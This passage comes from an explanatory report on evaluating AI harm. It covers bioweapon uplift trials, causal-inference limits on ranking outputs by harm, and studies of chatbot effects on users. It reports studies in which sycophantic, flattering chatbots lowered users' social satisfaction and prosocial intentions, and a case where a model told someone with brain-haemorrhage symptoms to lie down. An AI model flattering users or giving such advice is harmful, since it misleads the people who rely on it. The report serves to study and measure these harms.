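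The models in both trials date from mid-2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. Anthropic reported a trial with newer models in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders counted the critical failures in each plan, out of a possible 18, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

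| Model | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet, but no participant produced a complete plan. Plans that Mythos Preview wrote by itself, with extra software tools, averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists added little or nothing to what the model could do on its own.

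The groups are too small to rank the models with much confidence. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using the older Opus 4.5, but this may be due to chance or to the Opus 4.5 group having four days to use their 16 hours while the others had three. The trial also assessed only written plans, and Anthropic stresses that carrying out even a perfect plan would be difficult.

By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that a later model, Mythos 5, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The small effect in the Active Site trial is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

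### From novices to attackers

Potential victims care about how many attacks succeed. Let N₀ be the number of people who would attempt an attack if the model were unavailable, and q₀ the share of them who would succeed. Let N₁ and q₁ be the same quantities if the model is available. The expected number of additional successful attacks is then

N₁q₁ − N₀q₀

Suppose 1,000 people would attempt an attack with or without the model. If the model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of successes rises from one to two. If it also leads another 500 people to try, with the same 0.2% chance of success, the expected number rises to three.

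The formula contains only averages, so an average effect is the right kind of quantity for harm to others.

Attackers who can try again are an exception. Someone who fails because a model misled them might give up on the model and succeed with ordinary sources. If everyone could do this, the failures that models cause would no longer offset the successes they enable. At the rates observed in the Active Site trial, between 6.6% and 11.8% of people would be able to complete the core sequence either with a model or with ordinary sources, depending on how many the models enabled.

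A bigger difficulty is that the trial averages over recruits, while the formula averages over attackers. Suppose a model has no effect for 95 of 100 recruits but raises the success rate by 40 percentage points for the other five, who are unusually skilled and persistent. The average effect is 2 points. But if attackers mostly resemble those five, the effect among attackers is closer to 40 points.

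Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and incentives differ. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university-level training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that earlier experience made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence against that suggestion because 84% of their participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience.

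A trial also doesn't measure N₀ or N₁, or the other obstacles an attacker would face, so its results may be only loosely connected to harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably think much of the risk depends on things other than novices' laboratory skills.

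### Contamination, changing models and low power

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described several ways a trial can mismeasure uplift even among the people it recruits. One is contamination, when members of the control group use AI anyway. This is a particular problem for AI trials because almost anyone can open a chatbot, whereas the control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. If a model raises success by 10 percentage points and 30% of the control group secretly use it with the same benefit, the trial will show an uplift of only 7 points.

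Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the laptops they provided. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tracked use of the models on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most participants in the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Being paid this way may also have given participants less reason to try hard than a real attacker would have.

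The model may also change during a study. One interviewee noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests after an unannounced update. If an update reaches all participants at the same time, the trial still measures the effect of access to a changing product over those months. If it reaches only some of them, participants in the same group no longer receive the same treatment. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study gained access to Claude Opus 4 about halfway through, but only 11% used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

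People can also get better at using a model with practice. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model at first, but perhaps much more after six months. A trial measures how well its participants use a model during the trial, while a developer deciding whether to release the model wants to know how well people will use it over the next few years.

Small samples are a problem in nearly every trial. By a rough calculation, the Active Site trial would have had a four in five chance of detecting an effect only if the models had tripled completion of the core sequence, to about 20%. Romero-Severson and colleagues' trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large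 in its favour would still arise about a quarter of the time.

Researchers disagree about how to respond. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which would require much larger trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues think formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather record in detail where participants get stuck and how the AI helps them. Such records could show a developer which kinds of help to block, but they can't replace an estimate of how often the help makes a difference.

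As a precaution, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Under that approach, an inconclusive trial does not justify relaxing safeguards.

Measured uplift also depends on the task, because a model can't add much if most of the control group succeeds without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such tasks would also narrow the bounds, which are equal if the true success rate without the model is zero. In the Active Site trial, few people completed the core sequence without the models, but few completed it with them either, so there was almost no uplift to measure.

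## Can uplift evaluations rank outputs by harm?

An uplift evaluation that assigns outputs at random can rank them by harm if harm means the expected number of bad outcomes, because each group shows how often the bad outcome follows its output. It generally can't rank them if harm means the share of people who end up worse off than they would have been after a refusal. Counting bad outcomes is usually enough for harm to others, so this share matters mainly when the people at risk are the users themselves.

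Uplift evaluations have a further limitation under either definition. They randomise access to a whole AI system, not single outputs.

### A refusal and two outputs

Suppose a trial randomly gives each user a refusal, output 1 or output 2, and checks a month later who is fine.

| | Refusal | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Not fine | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Fraction harmed, compared with a refusal | 0% | 0% to 40% | 0% to 30% |

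Output 2 leads to the fewest bad outcomes, followed by output 1 and then the refusal. However, either output could harm the larger fraction of users. Output 1 might help 10 users in 100 and harm nobody, while output 2 helps 50 and harms 30. Output 2 would then harm more people despite being better on average. Alternatively, output 1 might help 50 users and harm 40, while output 2 helps 20 and harms nobody.

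Any value between 0% and 40% for output 1 is compatible with any value between 0% and 30% for output 2, because the trial never shows how the same person fares under two options.

Sometimes the ranges for the share of users harmed don't overlap, and the trial is enough to rank the outputs. Suppose that 50% of users are fine after a refusal, 90% after the first output and 30% after the second. The first output harms at most 10% of users, because only 10% are not fine after it. The second harms at least 20%, because the share who are fine falls from 50% to 30%. The ranges are 0% to 10% and 20% to 50%, so the second output must harm more users, apart from sampling error. This can happen only if one of the outputs does worse on average than a refusal, because otherwise both ranges start at zero and overlap.

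A cautious developer could rank the outputs by the top of each range. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, note that judging options by their worst case can be too conservative and may not produce a recommendation, especially when there are many options. Ranking by worst case also adds little here, because the top of each range in the table is the share of users who are not fine after the output, so the two outputs fall in the same order as they do by averages. The refusal ranks first whatever the data show, because harm is measured relative to the refusal and its own harm is therefore zero.

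An evaluation could also rank outputs by the share of people they help minus the share they harm. For yes-or-no outcomes, this difference equals the average effect, so a trial can measure it, but the ranking gives no separate information about harm. For graded outcomes, Sawant and Stensrud point out that trials often cannot show whether a treatment helps more people than it harms unless researchers make strong, untestable assumptions.

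A true ranking exists, but the trial doesn't show what it is. Because every output is compared with the same baseline, a refusal, each has a single fraction harmed, so the rankings cannot be circular as they were in the tuberculosis example.

### The additivity theorem

Koch and Imai (2025, revised June 2026) proved exactly which ways of scoring harm allow a trial to rank options.

A loss is a number for how bad it is to choose an option for a person. An ordinary loss depends only on what happens under the chosen option. For example, it might be 1 if the person has a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. The average of that loss over a population is the share of people with bad outcomes, which an ordinary A/B test compares between options. A counterfactual loss can also depend on what would have happened under the options not chosen.

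Let y₀, y₁ and y₂ be a person's outcomes under a refusal, output 1 and output 2, with 1 for fine and 0 for not fine. A loss is additive if it can be written as

loss(d; y₀, y₁, y₂) = c(y₀, y₁, y₂) + w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁) + w₂(d, y₂)

where d is the chosen option. Each w depends on the choice and on one potential outcome only. The term c can combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it must be the same whichever option the developer chooses.

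According to the theorem, data from a randomised trial identify the difference in average loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. A policy is a rule for choosing an option, possibly based on users' recorded traits. The theorem also covers non-randomised studies, provided that everyone had some chance of receiving each option and that, among people with the same recorded traits, the option received was unrelated to their potential outcomes.

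One half of the proof uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the average of an additive loss splits into the averages of the w terms and the average of c. Each w depends on a single potential outcome, and we can measure how common that outcome is in the trial group that received the corresponding option. The average of c remains unknown, but it is the same for every policy, so it cancels when we subtract one policy's average loss from another's.

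The other half shows that no other kind of loss will do. Take just a refusal and one output, and let D(y₀, y₁) be the loss from the output minus the loss from the refusal. Now compare two populations. In one, half the people are fine either way and half are not fine either way. In the other, the output helps half the people and harms the other half. In both populations, 50% are fine after a refusal and 50% are fine after the output, so no trial can tell them apart. If the trial data determine the average of D, it must therefore be the same in both populations, which requires

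D(1, 1) + D(0, 0) = D(0, 1) + D(1, 0)

Rearranging gives D(1, 1) − D(0, 1) = D(1, 0) − D(0, 0), so changing the outcome after a refusal changes D by the same amount whatever the outcome after the output. D is therefore the sum of a part that depends only on y₀ and a part that depends only on y₁. The loss from the output is the loss from the refusal plus D, so if we use the refusal's loss as c, the whole loss has the additive form. Koch and Imai use linear algebra to extend the argument to any finite number of options and grades of outcome.

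The fraction harmed fails this test. An output's loss is y₀ × (1 − y₁), which is 1 for a person who would be fine after a refusal but not after the output, and 0 for everyone else. A refusal's loss is always 0, so D is 1 for the people harmed and 0 for the other three types. The left side of the condition is then 0 and the right side is 1.

The problem remains when comparing two outputs with each other. The difference between their losses is y₀ × (1 − y₁) − y₀ × (1 − y₂) = y₀ × (y₂ − y₁). The outcome after a refusal, y₀, still multiplies the other two, and the trial never measures these outcomes together for one person.

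### Giving harm extra weight

The failure comes from treating harm differently from a failure to help. Suppose a developer gives output 2 one penalty point for each user it harms, and gives a refusal one penalty point for each user whom output 2 would have helped. If output 2 harms h users in 100, it helps 20 + h, because the number who are fine rises from 50 to 70. The refusal therefore gets 20 more penalty points than output 2 whatever h is, and the trial identifies this difference.

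If harm counts double, output 2 scores 2h points while the refusal still scores 20 + h. Output 2 is then better only if it harms fewer than 20 users in 100. The trial shows only that h is between 0 and 30, so we can't tell from it whether output 2 is better. As Koch and Imai note, mathematical versions of "do no harm" also give harm extra weight, and any difference in weight makes the loss non-additive.

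The theorem is about what a trial can identify in every possible population. A particular trial may still answer a question about a non-additive loss, as in the example where 90% and 30% of users were fine, but a developer who plans to use such a loss cannot count on this in advance.

Koch and Imai also provide a way to check whether a loss is additive before collecting data. The method is to list the loss for every option under every combination of potential outcomes, then test whether the resulting system of linear equations has a solution. With yes-or-no outcomes, two options require eight losses and ten options require 10,240, so the computation grows quickly as options are added.

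### What can an additive loss express?

With only two options, every additive loss ranks them the same way as some ordinary loss. Suppose a developer's loss adds 1 point when a user is not fine, and half a point of regret whenever the other option would have left her fine. In a trial where 50% of users are fine after a refusal and 60% are fine after output 1, the refusal scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 and the output scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. An ordinary loss of 1.5 points for each user who is not fine would give the same gap of 0.15, so the regret only makes bad outcomes count for more.

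With three or more options, an additive loss, unlike an ordinary loss, can account for whether the alternatives would have worked. Koch and Imai call this the difficulty of a decision, because choosing well is harder when few options would lead to a good outcome.

They illustrate this with the judge who can release an arrested person, impose supervision or order detention. In their hypothetical example, 40% of people would commit no crime if released, 45% would commit none under supervision, and nobody would commit one in detention. A crime adds 1 point to the loss, supervision adds 0.03 and detention adds 0.30. Detention also adds a regret penalty for each milder option that would have prevented a crime, and unnecessary supervision adds a tenth of that penalty. These figures give the following average losses.

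| Weight on regret | Release | Supervision | Detention | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.300 | Detention |
| 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.640 | Supervision |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.810 | Release |

The calculation uses only each option's success rate, which a randomised trial could measure. No ordinary loss could replace this calculation in every population. Detention always prevents crime in this example, so its score under an ordinary loss is the same in every population, even one where nearly everyone could safely go free.

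Similarly, a developer choosing between a refusal, general information and specific advice could penalize a refusal for each user who would have been fine after an answer. A trial can measure this penalty for unnecessary refusals. Harm is harder to replace with an additive penalty. The developer could penalize an output for every user who would have been fine after a refusal, whatever happened to that user after the output. This penalty is additive, but it would add the same 50% to the scores of output 1 and output 2, so it would not change their order.

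Monotonicity removes the restriction when outcomes are yes or no. With several options, monotonicity means that the options have a known order and that moving up the order never turns a good outcome into a bad one for anybody. Koch and Imai prove that every loss then has an additive form. If the order is refusal, output 1, output 2, the trial at the start of this section determines the share of people of each type: 50% have a good outcome under all three options, 10% only under the two outputs, 10% only under output 2, and 30% under none. But monotonicity already assumes that neither output harms anyone, and the assumption is doubtful for advice.

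A loss can also vary with users' recorded traits, so a trial can rank outputs separately for, say, new and long-term patients. Machine-learning researchers call estimating such differences "uplift modelling". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that this use of "uplift" is unrelated to uplift evaluations of AI systems.

### An application to bail decisions

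*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies additive losses to a trial in four Utah counties. Judges decided on bail from paper files. In a random half of the cases, they also saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on a person's age and criminal history. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests and simplifies the judges' choice to releasing the person or requiring cash bail.

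Judges were harsher than the score's recommendations. They required cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of the cases where they did not see the score and in 46.1% of the cases where they did.

Imai and colleagues had to specify how bad each result was to decide whether showing judges the score was an improvement. They gave a rearrest after release a weight of 1 and varied three other weights: one for cash bail itself, one for a rearrest after cash bail, and one for the regret over requiring bail from someone who would not have been rearrested if released. They repeated the analysis for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes.

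The preferred system changed with the weights. Decisions made with the score were more lenient, so they looked better as more weight was placed on avoiding cash bail. A small weight on regret generally strengthened the case for the score, but larger weights had less effect because the researchers' settings also increased the regret over releasing people whom cash bail would have kept from rearrest. For some weights, the data did not clearly favour either system.

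The results show that a ranking can depend on moral weights even when the trial identifies every quantity needed to calculate the loss. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that with two options an ordinary loss could have produced the same rankings, so the results don't show an advantage over ordinary losses.

Also, the trial randomised whether a judge saw the score, but the judge still chose between release and bail. When there are only two options, this is enough to compare judges who saw the score with judges who didn't, because an ordinary loss gives the same comparison and needs only the decisions and outcomes in each group. Evaluating the score's recommendations on their own, or a new rule for setting bail, requires knowing what would have happened to people if the judge had decided differently.

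Imai and colleagues therefore assume that, among cases with the same recorded information, the judges' decisions were unrelated to how people would respond to them. This is fairly plausible in Utah, because there was no live hearing and the researchers had all the material the judges saw, including the arresting officer's written account. A company that runs an AI assistant knows much less about what leads a user to act on the assistant's advice.

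### From access to outputs

Uplift trials randomise access to models, but the outputs depend on what each participant asks. The Active Site trial, for instance, can estimate the effect of eight weeks' access to several models, but not the effect of any one answer.

The average effect of access can hide a harmful kind of output. Suppose 90% of users with access receive sound advice, which raises their chance of being fine by 13 percentage points, and 10% receive bad advice, which lowers theirs by 17 points. The trial would measure an average gain of 10 points from access.

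Comparing users within the access group can also mislead. The assistant is more likely to tell people with severe symptoms to see a doctor. If 40% of users told to see a doctor are fine a month later, compared with 80% of users told to rest, the advice to see a doctor may still have been the better output for everyone who received it.

In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) explain why this problem is particularly serious for chatbots. They imagine a study that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then asks about their attitudes to democracy. A therapist assigned to the uncivil chatbot soon steers the conversation back to politeness, while an internet troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. Both were assigned the same chatbot, but their personalities shaped their conversations and probably their attitudes as well.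 The random assignment therefore identifies the effect of being given the uncivil chatbot, but not the effect of an uncivil conversation.

Fresh and Shin distinguish several effects researchers might want to estimate, including those of the opening message, a later message, the policy that governs all the chatbot's replies, and the conversation as a whole. Estimating each effect requires its own design or assumptions.

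The most direct way to rank outputs is to randomise them. For example, when a user asks whether to stop a medicine, the assistant could choose at random between two prepared answers and then continue as usual. The trial would estimate the effect of each answer, including any effect through the rest of the conversation. The result would apply to users who reach that point in a conversation, and might change if the developer altered the model's later replies.

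Without such a design, researchers must assume that, among users with the same traits and the same conversation so far, the output a user received was unrelated to her potential outcomes. This is easier to defend for AI systems than for human advisers, because AI systems usually generate text partly at random, so two users who have typed exactly the same things may receive different replies by chance. If the developer has recorded all of the model's inputs, comparing those users is close to a randomised trial. But long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so researchers would have to decide which ones are similar enough to group together, and the differences they ignore could bias the result.

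Developers often want to rank kinds of output, such as flattering and neutral answers. This is harder than ranking two fixed texts, because rewriting an answer to remove flattery may also make it shorter or less clear. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, found that simple estimates of a textual feature's effect can be badly biased because the text also carries other information. They propose changing the feature through a language model's internal workings, then correcting statistically for the text's other content. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes related work that uses a model's internal activations to separate the feature of interest from others.

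Sample size is a practical obstacle. By a rough calculation, a trial needs about 350 users per output for a four in five chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 70%. Ten outputs would take about 3,500 users, far more than a typical uplift study recruits. A company could reach that number by experimenting on its ordinary users, if it could find out how they fared afterwards. Even then, the trial would rank the outputs by average results, and the additivity theorem would still apply to the fraction harmed.

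### Judging a new model from an old trial

Developers replace models faster than they can run trials. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) examines what a completed trial reveals about a model it did not include. The method runs the new model on the old cases and checks whether its answers would have been right.

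Suppose an old trial tested a model that told 100 users whether their symptoms were an emergency, and later records show the correct answer for each user. A new model would have given 80 users the same answer as the old one. It would have corrected the old model's mistake for 15 users and made a new mistake for five.

| Users | Number | Fine with the old model | Possible number fine with the new model |
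|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer from both models | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the new model is right | 15 | 6 | 6 to 15 |
| Only the old model is right | 5 | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 66 to 79 |

The ranges depend on the assumption that a correct answer never leaves a person worse off than a wrong one. Without that assumption, anywhere from 60 to 80 users could be fine under the new model. The assumption narrows the range, but not enough to show that the new model is an improvement.

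The table also assumes that the same answer has the same effect whichever model gives it. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues relax this assumption because people may trust a more accurate model more. They assume instead that when a model performs better on similar cases, its correct answers do at least as much good and its wrong answers do at least as much damage. They also allow for a neutral answer, such as raising no alarm, which has the same effect as having no model.

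The researchers tested the method in simulations based on real bail data, where outcomes ran from 0 to 1 and they knew the true average for each new system. One experiment lowered the threshold at which a system warned the judge, so that it raised alerts for 80.2% of people instead of 28.1%. An earlier method gave a range 0.70 wide for the average outcome. The new method gave a range 0.33 wide, from 0.43 to 0.76, and the true value was 0.73. For a system with a newly designed risk score, the range was 0.62 to 0.74 and the true value was again about 0.73. Because the two ranges overlap, they could not have been used to rank these systems. The ranges contained the true average in all five experiments, but the researchers built most of the simulations to suit their method.

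Data from the old trial can refute some of the assumptions. If two tested models disagreed and people did better on average with the one that was wrong, then correct answers must sometimes do harm. As with monotonicity, passing the test doesn't prove the assumption.

The method is hard to apply to a general assistant because it works best when researchers know the correct answer for everyone in the trial, and the model's answer must not change what is correct. A diagnosis can meet both conditions. Advice about whether to leave a partner has no agreed correct answer, and a correct answer about a frightening illness could still lead someone to avoid treatment.

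The method also concerns the average outcome under a new model. It cannot show whether correct answers harm some people, because it assumes that no one is worse off with a correct answer than with a wrong one.

### Harm scores from human and model graders

Developers can also ask people or other AI models to grade how harmful outputs are. Sawant and Stensrud cite research by Andrikyan and colleagues (2024) in which medical experts judged a considerable portion of chatbots' medical advice "potentially harmful".

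Grading has advantages over a trial. Graders can assess a single output, whereas a trial measures the effect of having access to the assistant. They can assess dangerous answers that nobody could ethically give to trial participants, and rare ones that a trial would probably never produce. They can also identify what is wrong with an answer, such as a dangerous dose.

A grade is a judgement about a text, but how the text affects a user also depends on what she does with it. An answer that recommends stopping a medicine abruptly may deserve a bad grade even if most users check with a pharmacist first. An accurate answer may get a good grade and still harm a user who misreads it or has a condition she didn't mention. The baseline may also be unclear, because "potentially harmful" could mean worse than a refusal, worse than a doctor's advice, or simply wrong.

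Trials can show whether grades predict average outcomes. If a trial assigns outputs at random and those with worse grades are followed by more bad outcomes, a developer has some reason to use the grades for similar outputs that no trial has tested. Using correctness grades to bound the effects of a new model also requires assuming that correct answers do no harm.

The theorem still applies if graders estimate the fraction harmed directly. Suppose they estimate that output 1 harms 5% of users and output 2 harms 10%. Both estimates fall within the ranges from the trial at the start of this section, and would still do so if swapped. The trial could rule out an estimate of 35% for output 2, because at most 30% of users are not fine after it. Within the ranges, the ranking would depend on the graders' beliefs about which users would have been fine after a refusal. More graders, or graders who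 agree with each other, would make the estimates more consistent, but they could all share the same mistaken belief.

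## What is known about which users are harmed?

Randomised trials have found small average harms from some kinds of chatbot use, and a few suggest that some groups may fare worse than others. None can show which individuals were harmed. Much of the evidence about vulnerable users is also correlational, even when it comes from a randomised trial.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

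Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The differences between the randomised groups were also small. After adjustment for time spent, voice users scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than text users on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 lower on an emotional dependence scale from 1 to 5. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than people who could discuss anything, but 0.06 points less dependent. Problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences, was also lower among voice users and people who discussed personal topics.

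In Fang and colleagues' study, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less socialising. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomise usage time and participants largely chose how long to use the chatbot. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from 1 minute to nearly 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that doesn't account for a later break-up.

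Adjusting for time can also distort the randomised comparisons, because the groups spent different amounts of time chatting, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Suppose ordinary users chat for ten minutes by voice, but only unusually lonely people type for that long. Comparing voice and text users who both spend ten minutes would then make voice seem to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect on it. Comparing the groups as randomised, without adjusting for time, avoids this problem.

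Fang and colleagues also explored which participants did worse. Those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier, and those who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent. These are also correlations, so the same people might have been just as lonely after a month without ChatGPT. Estimating a conditional average effect requires comparing randomised groups among people who share a trait. One exploratory result comes close. Among people who socialised little at the start, those who discussed personal topics socialised less than those who could discuss anything (P = 0.02). This was one of many such comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

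A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. It too found that very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. Most users' conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional signals, such as seeking support or expressing affection. A change in so small a group would barely affect an average over all users.

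### Companionship and flattery

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive or intimate use had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. This is a correlation, and because the follow-up survey measured use, time with others and well-being together, unhappiness could have led to the use. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample had also dropped out by then.

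In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions had no detectable average effect on emotional or social health compared with the colder ones. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

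Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their feelings changed over the month. About 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimated that the warmer versions produced one additional case for every 23 users, a "number needed to harm" of 23.

Like the number needed to treat, this is a net figure. One in 23 is about 4 percentage points, which would fit rates of roughly 21% with the colder versions and 25% with the warmer ones. The warmer versions could then have caused the pattern in anywhere from 4% to 25% of users, or as many as one in 4, while preventing it in up to 21%. The profiles don't identify who was harmed either, because they record how each person changed during the month, and some people would have changed in the same way with a colder version.

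Whether an AI companion leaves a lonely user better or worse off also depends on what the user would do otherwise. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned person.

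Flattery seems to do a small amount of harm on average. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trival in which 1,364 Americans discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The flattering chatbot's users rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot's users. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

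The averages don't establish Ibrahim and colleagues' claim that flattery can have lasting effects "even on the median user". A gap of 0.19 points could mean that everyone lost 0.19, or that about one user in five lost a whole point and the rest lost nothing. The researchers found no sign that people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI responded differently. But in the three-week trial, they tested this for the four primary outcomes, which did not include social satisfaction.

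Some of the harm from flattery falls on people other than the user, such as a friend who never gets an apology. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants, in which flattering answers about personal conflicts made people less inclined to repair them.

Interviews can show how differently people experience the same product. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, and proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in. That would explain why average effects are close to zero. But people's own accounts of how they changed can't establish how they would have felt without the companion.

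### Health and personal advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

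These effects are averages, and the cases were imaginary, so nobody's health was at risk. The transcripts show one way a system can affect similar users differently. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, looked for harm that averages might hide. They randomised 2,302 people to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a personal problem or, in the control group, about hobbies. About three-quarters of those who discussed a problem later reported following the advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, average well-being was about the same in both groups. The researchers also counted people whose depression or anxiety had clearly worsened or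 had crossed a clinical threshold, and found roughly 6% to 8% in each group.

This is more informative than an average score, but equal rates are also a net result, so the advice could have harmed some people and protected just as many others.

### Safety ratings for particular users

An evaluator can also judge whether an answer suits a particular person. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) defines user welfare safety as how safe a model's advice is for a person who acts on it, given their circumstances and vulnerabilities. In the paper's example, someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and a chatbot suggests moderate dieting and exercise. That advice is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

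Kempermann and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without a profile and then with one. The ranges below span the three models' average scores.

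| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 to 5.1 | 4.6 to 5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.1 to 5.4 | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.0 to 4.5 | 4.4 to 4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.9 to 3.2 |

The answers did not change between the rows. For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe".

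Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could avoid the problem by describing their circumstances when they ask. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. The scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between ratings with and without the full profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant were nearly the same as those that users said they would be most likely to mention, and it made little difference which set the researchers added.

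The ratings are predictions of risk, so they measure neither harm to individuals nor a conditional average effect. Nobody acted on the advice, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI judge's ratings against those of human experts. A judge that reads about a user's debt, illness and isolation may also mark an answer down just because the user's life is risky. Like other harm grades, the ratings lack a clear baseline.

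Trials have tested the effects of giving chatbots more information about real users. Luettgau and colleagues randomised whether a chatbot had access to participants' personal details. With the details, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without them, and well-being at follow-up was slightly higher in the group whose details were shared. Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had no effect on users' emotional or social health. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people five days of relationship advice from a chatbot and found that how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. These results are averages over general samples, so they don't show whether more information about users makes advice safer for the most vulnerable. If it makes people more willing to follow advice,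 it could also make bad advice more harmful.

### Average effects within groups

Conditional average effects, which are average effects within groups of users who share measured characteristics, are a practical compromise between one overall average and the fraction of users harmed, which cannot be observed. They are practical because a trial can estimate them and a developer can act on them.

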